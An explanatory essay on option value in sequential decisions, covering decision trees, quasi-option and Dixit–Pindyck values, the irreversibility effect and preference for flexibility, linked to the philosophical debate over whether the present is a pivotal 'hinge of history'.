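# Option value in sequential decisions and whether the present is a pivotal period

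## The question, and the decision trees used to pose it

Option value is the extra expected value of keeping a later choice open. A town that leaves a valley unflooded can still build a dam there next year, but flooding the valley is permanent, so a fair comparison of the two has to include the value of the choice that flooding takes away. Economists began working out how to measure this value in the 1960s and 1970s, largely for decisions about rivers and wilderness. Philosophers who write about the long-run future have since taken up the related question of whether people alive now are making the choices that most of history will depend on, and whether the closing of options is evidence that they are.

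Every choice closes some futures. Someone who takes a job in Lisbon instead of one in Oslo gives up whatever would have followed from the Oslo job, and no later decision can bring back exactly that life. Over a long run of choices, the set of complete histories that can still happen can only shrink. People draw different conclusions from this. Some think the earliest choices mattered most, because the most futures were still possible then. Others think the choice to worry about is whichever one closes the most options, early or late. Someone who sees few options left may also conclude that little is still at stake.

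Part of the problem is that these conclusions conflate how many futures are still possible, how much one choice changes what will happen, and how much good a unit of money or work can do at a given time. Someone with only two options left has few possible futures, but the choice matters a great deal if one option is a catastrophe, whereas a choice among a thousand options matters little if they all lead to much the same outcome. And someone who faces a catastrophe but cannot tell which option leads to it may be unable to do much good with extra money, however much depends on the choice.

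### A tree with two steps

A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, with a value at the end of each path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts it with a simpler decision problem, in which the chooser picks one row of a table, once. A tree has several choice points. The chooser's option set at a choice point consists of the branches leaving it, whereas the reachable outcomes are all the end results that some sequence of later choices and chance events could still produce.

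A traveller must go North or South. North leads to a second choice, between outcomes worth 5 and 1. South leads to a second choice, between outcomes worth 4 and 3. The numbers measure how good each outcome is, on whatever scale the traveller cares about. At the start, the option set has two members, North and South, and four outcomes are reachable. After the first choice, the option set still has two members, but only two outcomes are reachable.

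An option set can also grow. People today can put a satellite into orbit, which nobody in the Bronze Age could do. But satellites were reachable from the Bronze Age through a very long series of choices and accidents. The number of reachable outcomes, counted as complete paths through a fixed tree, can only stay the same or shrink, even while the option sets along the way grow. Much confusion comes from mixing up option sets and reachable outcomes.

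The standard way to choose the traveller's route is backward induction, which MathWorld's *Backward Induction* describes for any finite sequence of decisions. The method starts at the end of the tree and works towards the beginning. At the northern fork the traveller would take 5 over 1, so that fork is worth 5. At the southern fork the traveller would take 4 over 3, so that fork is worth 4. The first choice is then between 5 and 4, and the traveller should go north. The 1 and the 3 are no longer part of the comparison. They are reachable, but a traveller who chooses well will never end up there, and the answer would be the same if the 1 were minus 1,000.

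If a fair coin now decides the second step, the usual measure of each first step is its expected value, which is the sum of the possible results' values, each multiplied by its probability. North's expected value is half of 5 plus half of 1, or 3, and South's is half of 4 plus half of 3, or 3.5.

| First choice | Outcomes still reachable | Value if the traveller makes the second choice well | Expected value if a coin makes it |
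|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 or 1 | 5 | 3 |
| South | 4 or 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

When a coin settles the second step, South becomes the better first move. The outcomes are the same as before, and each first move leaves the same ones reachable. The recommendation reversed only because the second step is settled differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with a person in place of the coin. In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay on their island forever. He can have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation. Or he can sail unrestrained and choose later between staying on the island and carrying on home with his dignity intact. He likes that last outcome best. But he knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay, so beforehand, sailing unrestrained is worth only as much to him as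 life on the island, and he is right to choose the mast. The encyclopedia calls a planner naïve if they assume that every path through the tree is available and head for the best one. A sophisticated planner predicts what their later self will choose and plans backwards from there.

Ulysses has fewer options but better prospects when he is tied to the mast, so the number of open options cannot by itself measure how well placed someone is. The case also reveals an assumption in the North and South calculation, that whoever chooses at the second fork wants what the traveller wants. That is a large assumption if the later choosers are other people, or generations not yet born.

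### Dams, and the next few centuries

The economists' version of the question came out of a dispute over Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the north-western United States, where power companies wanted to build another dam. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) treated the dam as an irreversible choice, meaning one that removes later options that can't be restored, or only at great cost. They thought irreversibility was central, because much of the conflict between developing and preserving would vanish if people could turn a reservoir back into a canyon. In their model, developed land never reverts to wilderness. It can therefore be right to hold off on a project whose benefits exceed its costs today, if one would want to undo it in the fairly near future. As in the two-step tree, one works out the later decision first and uses it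 to make the earlier one.

By ordinary practice the dam looked clearly better, with benefits of about $2.9 million a year against roughly $900,000 in the first year for the fishing and hunting it would destroy. But the dam's advantage over other sources of power would shrink as generating technology improved, while demand for wild places was growing. Once Fisher and colleagues allowed for both trends, preservation needed to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam over the long run, and their $900,000 estimate was some eleven times that. They imputed the value of a day's fishing or hunting rather than deriving it from a systematic study of demand. Still, when they raised their main assumptions by a quarter, one at a time, the required figure moved by at most about half, far too little to close the elevenfold gap.

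That calculation includes no uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher (1974) added uncertainty in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, along with the idea that waiting may be worth something because the chooser will know more later.

The philosophers' version goes back to Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be "the most important in human history", and gave this as the reason why the part of ethics that deals with future generations matters most. The now-familiar line "We live during the hinge of history" comes from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit argued there that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have still greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely, humanity would survive "its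 most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 Parfit said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, as then seemed fairly likely, this might be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation and they might destroy themselves first. Parfit (2017) wrote that what now matters most is how people respond to the risks to humanity's survival.

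A decision tree of this picture has an extinction branch, after which there are no further choices. The danger of extinction is near for a few centuries and then, if all goes well, recedes. Parfit did little to defend this picture. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) observes that the books assert the claim in passing, and finds one argument for it in the 2015 talk. The argument is that many dangers, such as a large asteroid, threaten a species that lives on one planet far more than one that has spread out.

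The debate over whether Parfit was right took off in September 2019, when MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, posted an early version of that paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The forum's topic page, *Hinge of history*, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed Parfit's claim, and includes contributions to the debate from as late as October 2025. Much of the disagreement is about what the claim means. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, while MacAskill asks about people alive today and measures how pivotal a time is by how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then. He concedes that this definition may be quite far from what Parfit had in mind, and he thinks the claim is quite unlikely to be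 true when read this way.

The choice of measure affects which times count as influential. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of the human race but no way of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have used resources to do much expected good. He also considers the simplest argument that the earliest choices matter most, which is that people who live earlier have more lives ahead of them to affect. He thinks this is clearly true but makes little difference, because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle of the sequence. This reply concerns the number of lives affected, and leaves open whether early choices rule out more possibilities and whether ruling out possibilities is what makes a choice important.

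### Three ways for options to disappear

Some options are already gone when a decision tree begins. The Hells Canyon model, for example, starts with a certain amount of land already developed. Such a loss is the same on every branch, so it cannot by itself favour one branch over another, but it can change the value of the remaining options. Fisher and colleagues expected severely diminishing returns from making the proposed dam any larger, because a much larger one would have raised the water enough to reduce the drop used by existing dams upstream.

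Other options disappear because of what the chooser does now. Going North removes the 4 and the 3, and flooding the canyon removes the canyon. Doing nothing can also remove options, as *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann 1986) showed with the case of a polluted lake. Nutrients from sewage feed algae, the algae crowd out the life that people value, and a less desirable fish may replace the trout. If the build-up stops early enough, the trout can come back, though perhaps only after many years and perhaps not completely. If it stops too late, they may never return, even in clean water. An authority that controls pollution now can allow the discharges again if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but one that waits may find that the lake can no longer recover. Inaction therefore belongs in the option set, and any options it destroys count as removed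 by that choice.

Some options will close no matter what anyone does now. Fisher and Hanemann point out that toxic substances can remain in a lake's sediment and leak back out long after the runoff that carried them there has stopped. Suppose enough has already settled to kill the trout within ten years. People can still fish there this summer, but the fishery will close with or without new controls, so its closing is no reason to adopt them, though anyone who wants to fish there has a reason to go soon. The passing of time has a similar effect on a larger scale, since each generation that goes by leaves less future for anyone to influence.

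The same loss can fall under different headings for different choosers. Going North would remove the outcome worth 4 for the traveller at the start, but the traveller at the northern fork has already lost it. It is not always possible to tell which heading applies. Fisher and Hanemann were interested in the case where continued pollution is certain to do irreversible damage after some critical period, but nobody knows when that period falls. The authority then cannot tell whether this year's decision is the one that counts or whether that decision was made some years ago.

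The claim that the present is pivotal depends heavily on this sorting, because a century could lose many possible futures entirely through choices made long before or processes that nobody alive can stop. MacAskill argues that if the risk of extinction were high but people could do nothing to reduce it, the risk would be of historical interest but would not help them decide what to do.

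## The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher added uncertainty to the dam problem and found that a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will be too quick to build, even if the planner is not risk-averse. The economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

The model has two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a valley or preserves it. Development is permanent, so only a planner who preserves the valley chooses again in the second period, and by then the planner knows what the valley is worth. The planner's preferences stay the same throughout, so the model doesn't cover the separate problem of people who can't predict their future preferences.

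### What it is worth to learn first

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a forest that could become farmland. Preserving the forest through both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it in the first period and clearing it in the second is worth 140 in either case. Suppose the two cases are equally likely.

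Suppose keeping a forest is worth 320 in the good case and 60 in the bad one, clearing it is worth 140 in either case, and the two cases are equally likely. A planner who won't learn which case holds before the later choice does best to keep the forest, which has an expected value of 190. If the planner will learn in time, they can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one, which raises the expected value to 230. The difference of 40 is the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning before a later choice, given that the planner does not clear the forest now.

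Both planners take averages and pick the best action, but they do it in a different order. The uninformed planner averages over the two cases and then picks the action with the higher average. The informed planner picks the better action in each case, and the averaging comes afterwards. With E for expected value and max for the larger of two values, this gives

quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

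or E[max] minus max[E] for short. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. An informed planner who kept the forest in both cases would get 190, exactly as the uninformed one does, and will depart from that plan only where departing is an improvement. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem which implies that the average of the larger of two varying numbers is never below the larger of their averages.

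Quasi-option value can be zero. If the forest were worth 150 in the bad case instead of 60, the planner would keep it regardless of the news, so the news would have no value. The OECD stresses that quasi-option value is also zero if nobody can learn anything by waiting, no matter how uncertain the outcome or how permanent the loss.

A planner who clears the forest for farmland today cannot act on what they learn next year. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of preserving the forest but not of developing it, which strengthens the case for waiting. Clearing now can still be the better choice, because waiting means a year without the farmland.

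### The value of being able to wait

Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea through finance. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. In their basic case, as Fisher describes it, a firm can build a factory at a cost it can never recover. The factory will make one widget a year forever, and next year the price of widgets will rise or fall and then stay constant.

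Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 today, the price from next year on will be 150 or 50 with equal chance, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now gains 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, for a gain of 650. Because that gain has a one-in-two chance and comes a year later, waiting is worth about 295 today.

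The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the value of being free to invest now or later, with learning in between, minus the value of having to decide now or never. Here it is about 295 minus 100, or 195. It compares someone who is allowed to wait with someone who isn't, whereas the quasi-option value in the forest example compares two planners who both wait, only one of whom learns anything.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) adds a value that the two measures leave out. Being able to carry out a rejected project later is worth something even if the planner learns nothing in the meantime, and Traeger calls this the simple option value. It is the expected value of leaving the valley alone now, with the right to develop it later but no new information, minus the expected value of leaving it alone forever. Like quasi-option value, it is never negative, because a planner who has the right to develop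 later need not use it.

The full advantage of waiting over never developing is the sum of the simple option value, which comes from being able to develop later, and the quasi-option value, which comes from being better informed by then.

### When to act now

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a project if its net present value is positive. Net present value is the expected gain from going ahead today compared with never going ahead, with later costs and benefits discounted to what they are worth today. Traeger shows that for a planner who expects to learn, the right test is stricter. Acting now is strictly best if, and only if,

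net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

In the proof, both sides measure a gain over never doing the project. The left side is the gain from acting now, and the right side is the gain from waiting.

Subtracting the simple option value from both sides leaves the cost of delay on the left, which is what the planner would lose by doing the same project later without having learned anything. The planner should then act only if this cost exceeds the value of learning. Bernanke (1980) had already given business investors a rule of this form in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*.

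Traeger applies the rule to a project that costs 1 and has an equal chance of paying off 2 or nothing. A discount factor, β, converts next period's values into today's. If β is 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now. The project's expected payoff equals its cost, so its net present value is zero, and by the ordinary test the planner is indifferent between investing and not investing. The simple option value is also zero, because the project's expected net payoff will still be zero next period. But a planner who waits will learn whether the project would succeed and will invest only if it would, gaining 1. That happens half the time and one period later, so waiting is worth half of β.

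If the payoff for success rises to 4, the project has a net present value of 1, so the ordinary test favours it. Waiting without learning would bring the same gain a period later, so the simple option value is β. Waiting with learning brings a gain of 3 half the time, which is worth 1.5β. The difference, again half of β, is the quasi-option value. Waiting is therefore best if 1.5β is more than 1, that is, if β is above 2/3.

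| Payoff | β | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 4 or 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 4 or 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Act now |

With a payoff of 4 or 0 and a β of 0.9, waiting loses 0.1 through delay and gains 0.45 through learning, so the planner should wait. With a β of 0.5, waiting loses 0.5 and gains 0.25, so the planner should build at once, even though building closes an option and leaving it open would have brought valuable information. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone can easily mislead the planner. At a β of 0.9, net present value is 1 and quasi-option value is 0.45, which seems to favour building, but building yields 0.35 less than waiting.

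The last row also shows how quasi-option value can mislead. It is 0.25, but someone who ought to build today would pay nothing for a promise of better information next year, because they could use that information only if they waited. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) distinguishes the option value in the Arrow–Fisher model, which is conditional on waiting, from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

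Traeger also considers a project that looks bad, with a payoff of either 1.5 or 0. Its net present value is −0.25, so nobody should build it today. Waiting is still worth 0.25β, because the project may prove worth building next year. A planner who permanently rejected the project after the first assessment would lose that value.

### Are the two traditions measuring the same thing?

Fisher, who co-wrote the 1974 model, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are formally equivalent. The equivalence was appealing partly because it would let environmental economists borrow from the much larger body of work on financial options. Fisher also gave an intuitive argument that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if one expects to learn something, and information is valuable only if one can postpone the decision, so the two values seem to be the same.

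Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the proof fails. The middle row of the table is a counterexample, with a quasi-option value of 0.45 and a Dixit–Pindyck value of 0.35. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what someone gains or loses by postponing if they learn nothing. In that row, postponing reduces a gain of 1 to 0.9, so the pure postponement value is −0.1, and adding it to 0.45 gives 0.35.

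Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) point out in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that the two values can coincide if even a planner who expects to learn nothing would wait this period, but differ if that planner would go ahead. Fisher's mistake was to implicitly assume the first case, while Mensink and Requate discussed only the second.

In Traeger's formula, the Dixit–Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus the simple option value, minus any positive net present value. If the result is negative, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. The Dixit–Pindyck and quasi-option values are equal in the first row of the table because the project there is worth nothing without learning, so all the value of waiting comes from learning.

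The Dixit–Pindyck value gives a simpler decision rule. Waiting is best if the value is positive, and the ordinary net present value test applies if it is zero. The other two values are more useful for understanding why waiting is better, since they separate the value of learning from the cost of delay. Authors still mix up the labels. The OECD cites Traeger's distinction but then defines quasi-option value as the advantage of waiting over the better of developing now and preserving forever. That advantage is the Dixit–Pindyck value whenever waiting is best.

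### An older "option value", and how large these values are

Environmental economists also use "option value" in an older sense, which Fisher traces to work by Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman in 1971. Suppose someone may or may not want to visit a park in future. Their option price is the most they would pay now to be sure of access. Their expected benefit is the average, across possible futures, of how much they would gain from access beyond what a visit costs. Option value in this older sense is the option price minus the expected benefit.

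This value depends on how a person feels about risk, and it can be negative. Someone who would visit the park only in years when they had money to spare may offer less than the average benefit, because paying in advance means also paying in lean years, when money matters more to them. Someone who would visit mostly in lean years may offer more. Unlike this value, quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value come from being able to learn something and then choose again. They exist even for people who are indifferent to risk, and they are never negative.

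There are few estimates of quasi-option value for real environmental decisions. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but had considerably less effect than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa gave a much bigger figure. The compensation people seemed to want for committing now instead of taking another year to learn more was over three quarters of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. But the sample was only 158, and what people say they would pay may not match how much a year's wait would improve their decisions.

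The OECD also warns against listing quasi-option value among a forest's benefits, alongside timber and tourism. Quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision well, and a planner who has already solved the whole decision tree does not need to calculate it separately.

### When waiting also closes options

In the valley, only one of the two actions permanently closes off options, but in many real choices both do to some degree. If a firm waits, a rival may build first. If a government waits to control pollution, it may be stuck with the damage, as with the polluted lake. Controlling pollution is also partly irreversible, because nobody can recover the money spent on specialised equipment.

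Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* models both the permanence of pollution and the permanence of spending to reduce it. A pollutant builds up, decays slowly, and fluctuates randomly. The government can cut emissions once, at a cost it can't recover, and must choose the pollution level at which to do so. If the randomness is small, a slight increase in it may raise or lower that threshold. When cutting emissions is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, the permanence of the pollution tends to matter more, and the government should act earlier. As the cuts become more expensive, the sunk cost matters more. A government that ignores uncertainty may therefore give too little weight to either one, and it isn't possible to say in advance which.

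In Saphores and Carr's model, the future stock of pollution is uncertain, and if that uncertainty is large enough, the threshold for cutting emissions falls to zero and the government should cut immediately. This is because damage rises faster than the stock. If damage is the square of the stock, for example, a stock of 10 does damage of 100, but an even chance of 5 or 15 does expected damage of 125, while the equipment costs the same. Pindyck had earlier found that more uncertainty is a reason to delay, but in his model the uncertainty was about how much society would mind the pollution. Saphores and Carr think their model is much too simple for global warming, since it leaves out technological change and allows only a single cut. It does show that waiting to learn more can be a mistake even when there is a great deal of uncertainty, and that what the uncertainty is about matters as well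 as its size.

### Learning by acting

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whatever the planner does, but sometimes the only way to get it is to start the project. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of a country that may or may not have oil worth extracting, and is more likely to find out the deeper it drills. The planner would learn nothing by waiting. They cite Miller and Lad (1984) and Freeman (1984), which showed that if only development produces information, it is best to develop at least a small part now.

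Traeger's numbers show why building on a small part of the valley first can be worth more than either building on all of it or waiting. The project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the discount factor β is 0.9. If the planner can learn nothing without building, developing the whole valley today is worth 1 and waiting a year is worth only 0.9. But suppose the planner can build on a tenth of the valley and learn from it how the rest would turn out. That tenth is worth 0.1. The other nine tenths are worth nine tenths of 1.35, or about 1.22, because the planner will develop them only if the test goes well. The total is about 1.32, and most of the valley stays wild if the test goes badly.

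A chance to learn by building can lead to more preservation. Attanasi and Montesano (2011), in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions*, show this for a planner who may also learn something without building. They call the extra value of being able to learn through development the testing value. One of their examples is a holiday village in untouched countryside. Researchers can interview local people and possible tourists beforehand, but the more of the village is built, the faster everyone finds out whether tourists come and whether the locals can live with it. In their model, a planner who can't learn by building either develops everything or preserves everything, but the chance to learn this way leads some planners who would have developed everything to hold part of the land back.

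They also found, to their surprise, that the testing value can be larger when outside research is more likely to succeed, even though such research might seem to make the test redundant. This happens because land that the planner holds back until the test is done can also benefit if the researchers get an answer first.

A lot depends on how small a useful test can be. In another of their examples, cutting down a few trees reveals little about whether logging will drive a species to extinction, and learning more requires cutting down more of the forest. Such a test may destroy much of what it was meant to protect.

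### When better information favours the less flexible choice

The prospect of learning more can lead people to choose a more flexible option today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. It seems that this should always happen, and Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it does for an all-or-nothing choice like the one about the valley. Better information later can't change the expected value of developing now or lower the value of preserving. So if preserving is best when the planner expects to learn a little, it is still best when they expect to learn a lot.

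The effect is less reliable when the choice is one of degree. Epstein first considered a planner who can pave over any share of some farmland. The effect still holds there, as the planner paves less if more information is coming. But it can fail for someone who spends some of their wealth now and saves the rest, and who will learn something about the return on those savings before deciding how much to save in the next period. Saving is the flexible choice because spent money is gone. Better information lets them put their savings to better use, but it also means they can expect to be better off later, and so can afford to spend more now.

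Which of these is stronger depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, a 1 per cent rise in spending lowers the value of an extra pound by about 1 per cent. In Epstein's model, people who expect better information save more if their coefficient is below 1, save less if it is above 1, and don't change their saving if it is exactly 1.

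Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found something similar for substances that may turn out to be harmful, such as carbon dioxide. In their model, people benefit from using the substance in each of two periods. It causes damage in the second period in proportion to how much has built up, and scientists may find out beforehand how severe the damage will be. The paper examines whether the prospect of better science is a reason to use less now, as a supporter of the precautionary principle might hope.

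The prospect of learning more about a possibly harmful substance has two opposing effects on how much of it people should use now. People in the second period will adapt to what they learn, so on average they will do better, and there is less need to make sacrifices for them. But they will also respond more strongly to the news, for example by using a lot of the substance if it looks safe. That exposes them to more risk as seen from today, which is a reason for caution. The second effect outweighs the first, so that better information calls for less use now, only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier. If v is the value of consumption and each prime denotes a derivative, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″.

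If someone has constant relative risk aversion γ and consumes c, their absolute risk aversion is γ/c and their prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition therefore holds only when γ is below 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings problem. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does little to settle whether people fall above or below that threshold.

In their simulations with a γ of 0.5, going from no information to the most informative case they tried cut first-period use from 10 to 4. Use fell to less than 2 when they also added irreversibility by assuming that people can stop adding to the stock of the substance but can't remove any. With a γ of 2 and the same assumption, a small improvement in information sometimes lowered first-period use slightly and sometimes raised it.

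In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) think that economists have made too much of these exceptions. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm orders machines first and hires workers later. Better information can lead the firm to order more machines or fewer, which Epstein took as a sign that the effect is not reliable. Narain and colleagues reply that which order is more flexible depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a small order lets the firm produce a wider range of output, and if they can't, a large order does. By this definition, better information always moves the firm towards flexibility. The definition is reasonable for a factory, but it preserves the irreversibility effect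 partly by changing what counts as flexible.

Narain and colleagues accept that the savings example is a real exception. In simulations that varied people's attitudes to risk separately from their willingness to shift consumption between periods, saving fell only when people were unwilling to shift it, whatever their attitude to risk. Narain and colleagues consider this a rather special case. That seems too quick, since wanting a steady standard of living is not unusual. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a more helpful test, under which the effect holds if information is worth more to people the more flexible they are.

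The prospect of learning more is never a reason to go ahead with a permanent, all-or-nothing step such as building a dam, provided the information will arrive whether or not one acts. When the decision is how much to emit or how much to save, that prospect alone does not determine whether one should hold back.

### Open options and important dates

All of these values compare the actions open to a chooser at one time. They can show that waiting this year is better than building, but not how this year compares with other years. If every annual assessment of a valley for fifty years favored waiting over building by the same margin, the option to build would be worth a good deal in each year, but no year would matter more than the others.

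A choice can also matter a great deal when waiting has no option value. A doctor who knows which antidote a poisoned patient needs, and has ten minutes to give it, would learn nothing useful by waiting. The quasi-option value is zero, but the patient's life depends on what the doctor does.

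## The value of more options when future preferences are unknown

The planner in the valley doesn't know what the valley is worth, but their preferences stay the same. People often know what their options are but not what they will prefer later. For example, someone booking a restaurant for a dinner three months away can read every menu in town and still not know whether they will want salad or steak.

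Economists treat this as a choice among menus, where a menu is any set of options. A person picks a menu today and one item from it later. The problem is to work out, before the later choice, what each menu is worth.

### Kreps's theorem

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered a person who can compare any two menus drawn from a finite list of items. He assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so someone who likes menu A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. He also assumed that removing items from a menu never improves it, and that if an item adds nothing to one menu, it adds nothing to any larger menu that contains the first. For example, someone who sees no point in adding tea to a menu of coffee will see no point in adding it to a menu of coffee and water.

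Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if they had a list of tastes they might have later, and expected to pick the best item on the menu under whichever taste they turned out to have. In symbols, the value of a menu is

V(menu) = sum over possible tastes s of max U(item, s)

where U(item, s) is the item's worth to someone with taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. This is the E[max] of the forest example, with tastes in place of facts about the forest.

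The theorem is surprising because its conditions don't include tastes or probabilities. The evidence for those tastes and probabilities is a person's wish to keep options open. Someone certain to want steak values a menu of steak and salad exactly as much as a menu of steak alone. Only someone who is unsure will strictly prefer the menu with both to a menu with either one alone.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives figures that show how this works. Suppose the figures describe what films are worth to someone making a shortlist for Saturday, when they are equally likely to be lively or tired. An action film would be worth 5 if they are lively and −5 if they are tired, a quiet film −3 if lively and 3 if tired, and a mild comedy 0 either way.

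| Shortlist | Best film if lively | Best film if tired | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one film | | | 0 |
| Action, comedy | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Quiet, comedy | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Action, quiet | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Action, quiet, comedy | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The action film and the quiet film are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 4. Adding the comedy to that pair makes no difference, because in every mood the person would choose one of the other two. But the comedy adds 2.5 to a shortlist with only the action film on it. An option's value depends on which others are already there, and a shortlist of a hundred comedies like this one would be worth less than a shortlist of the action film and the quiet film.

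The comedy, which is the safe option, is redundant only if the person can wait to choose until they know their mood. Foster, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that if they had to commit to a film before then, and mainly wanted to avoid a bad evening, they would pick the comedy.

### Working out which tastes a person expects

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, call the possible later tastes subjective states. They are subjective because the economist infers them from how a person ranks menus instead of listing them in advance. The difficulty with Kreps's version is that very different lists of states can fit the same person's rankings.

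Their example is someone who chooses among menus made from three items and always prefers a longer menu. This person meets all of Kreps's conditions. They might expect to have one of three tastes, each of which gives 2 to a different item and 1 to the other two. If we add up the value of a menu's best item under each taste, any single item is worth 4, any pair 5, and all three 6. Or they might expect tastes that rank the items 1-3-2, 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, and give 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The totals are then 3, 5 and 6. Longer menus are worth more under both sets of tastes, so we can't tell from the person's ranking of menus which set they expect.

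Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, one menu offers item 1 and a coin toss between items 2 and 3, and a larger menu adds a coin toss between items 1 and 2. On the first list of tastes, both menus are worth 5. On the second, the smaller menu is worth 4.5 and the larger one 5, because someone who ranks the items 2-1-3 would choose the added coin toss. They proved that if the later tastes follow the ordinary rules of expected value, essentially only one list fits.

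A person's ranking of menus doesn't show how likely they think each of their possible future tastes is. A one-half chance of valuing an item at 10 adds as much to a menu as a one-quarter chance of valuing it at 20. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, separate probability from value by also looking at what people later choose. These choices also show whether people predicted their tastes correctly. Someone who pays extra for a restaurant that serves both steak and salad, and then orders steak every time, was probably wrong to expect a taste for salad. Someone who sometimes picks an item they saw no value in adding to the menu, and not just to break a tie, failed to anticipate one of their tastes.

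All of this requires a list of the possible options. The theorem allows for circumstances the chooser can't describe, but not for options nobody has thought of yet.

### Freedom of choice for its own sake

In Ahn and Sarver's model, an added option is valuable only if there is some chance of choosing it. Many people think freedom of choice is also valuable in itself. Foster describes Jill, a new graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. In one case she can enter any of a wide range of careers and picks civil engineering. In another, it is the only career open to her. If her preferences are certain, Kreps's formula gives the two menus the same value. People who value choice in itself would say that Jill has less in the second case, even though she ends up in the same job.

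The simplest way to measure this freedom is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting follows from three assumptions that look harmless:

- All menus with one item offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing a shared item from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

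Tea alone offers as much freedom as coffee alone, so tea and milk offer as much as coffee and milk. Milk alone offers as much as juice alone, so coffee and milk offer as much as coffee and juice. Tea and milk therefore offer as much as coffee and juice, and in the same way any two menus with the same number of items offer equal freedom. Adding a second item to a one-item menu always increases freedom, so the third assumption implies that adding each further item does too.

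Foster traces the result mainly to the first assumption. If one keeps it and weakens the other two considerably, the only rankings left are counting, counting up to some maximum, and treating all menus as equal. But the first assumption is hard to accept when there is any information about what people want. It implies that someone whose only option is a job they love has no more freedom than someone whose only option is a job they hate. Foster thinks counting makes sense when there is no other information.

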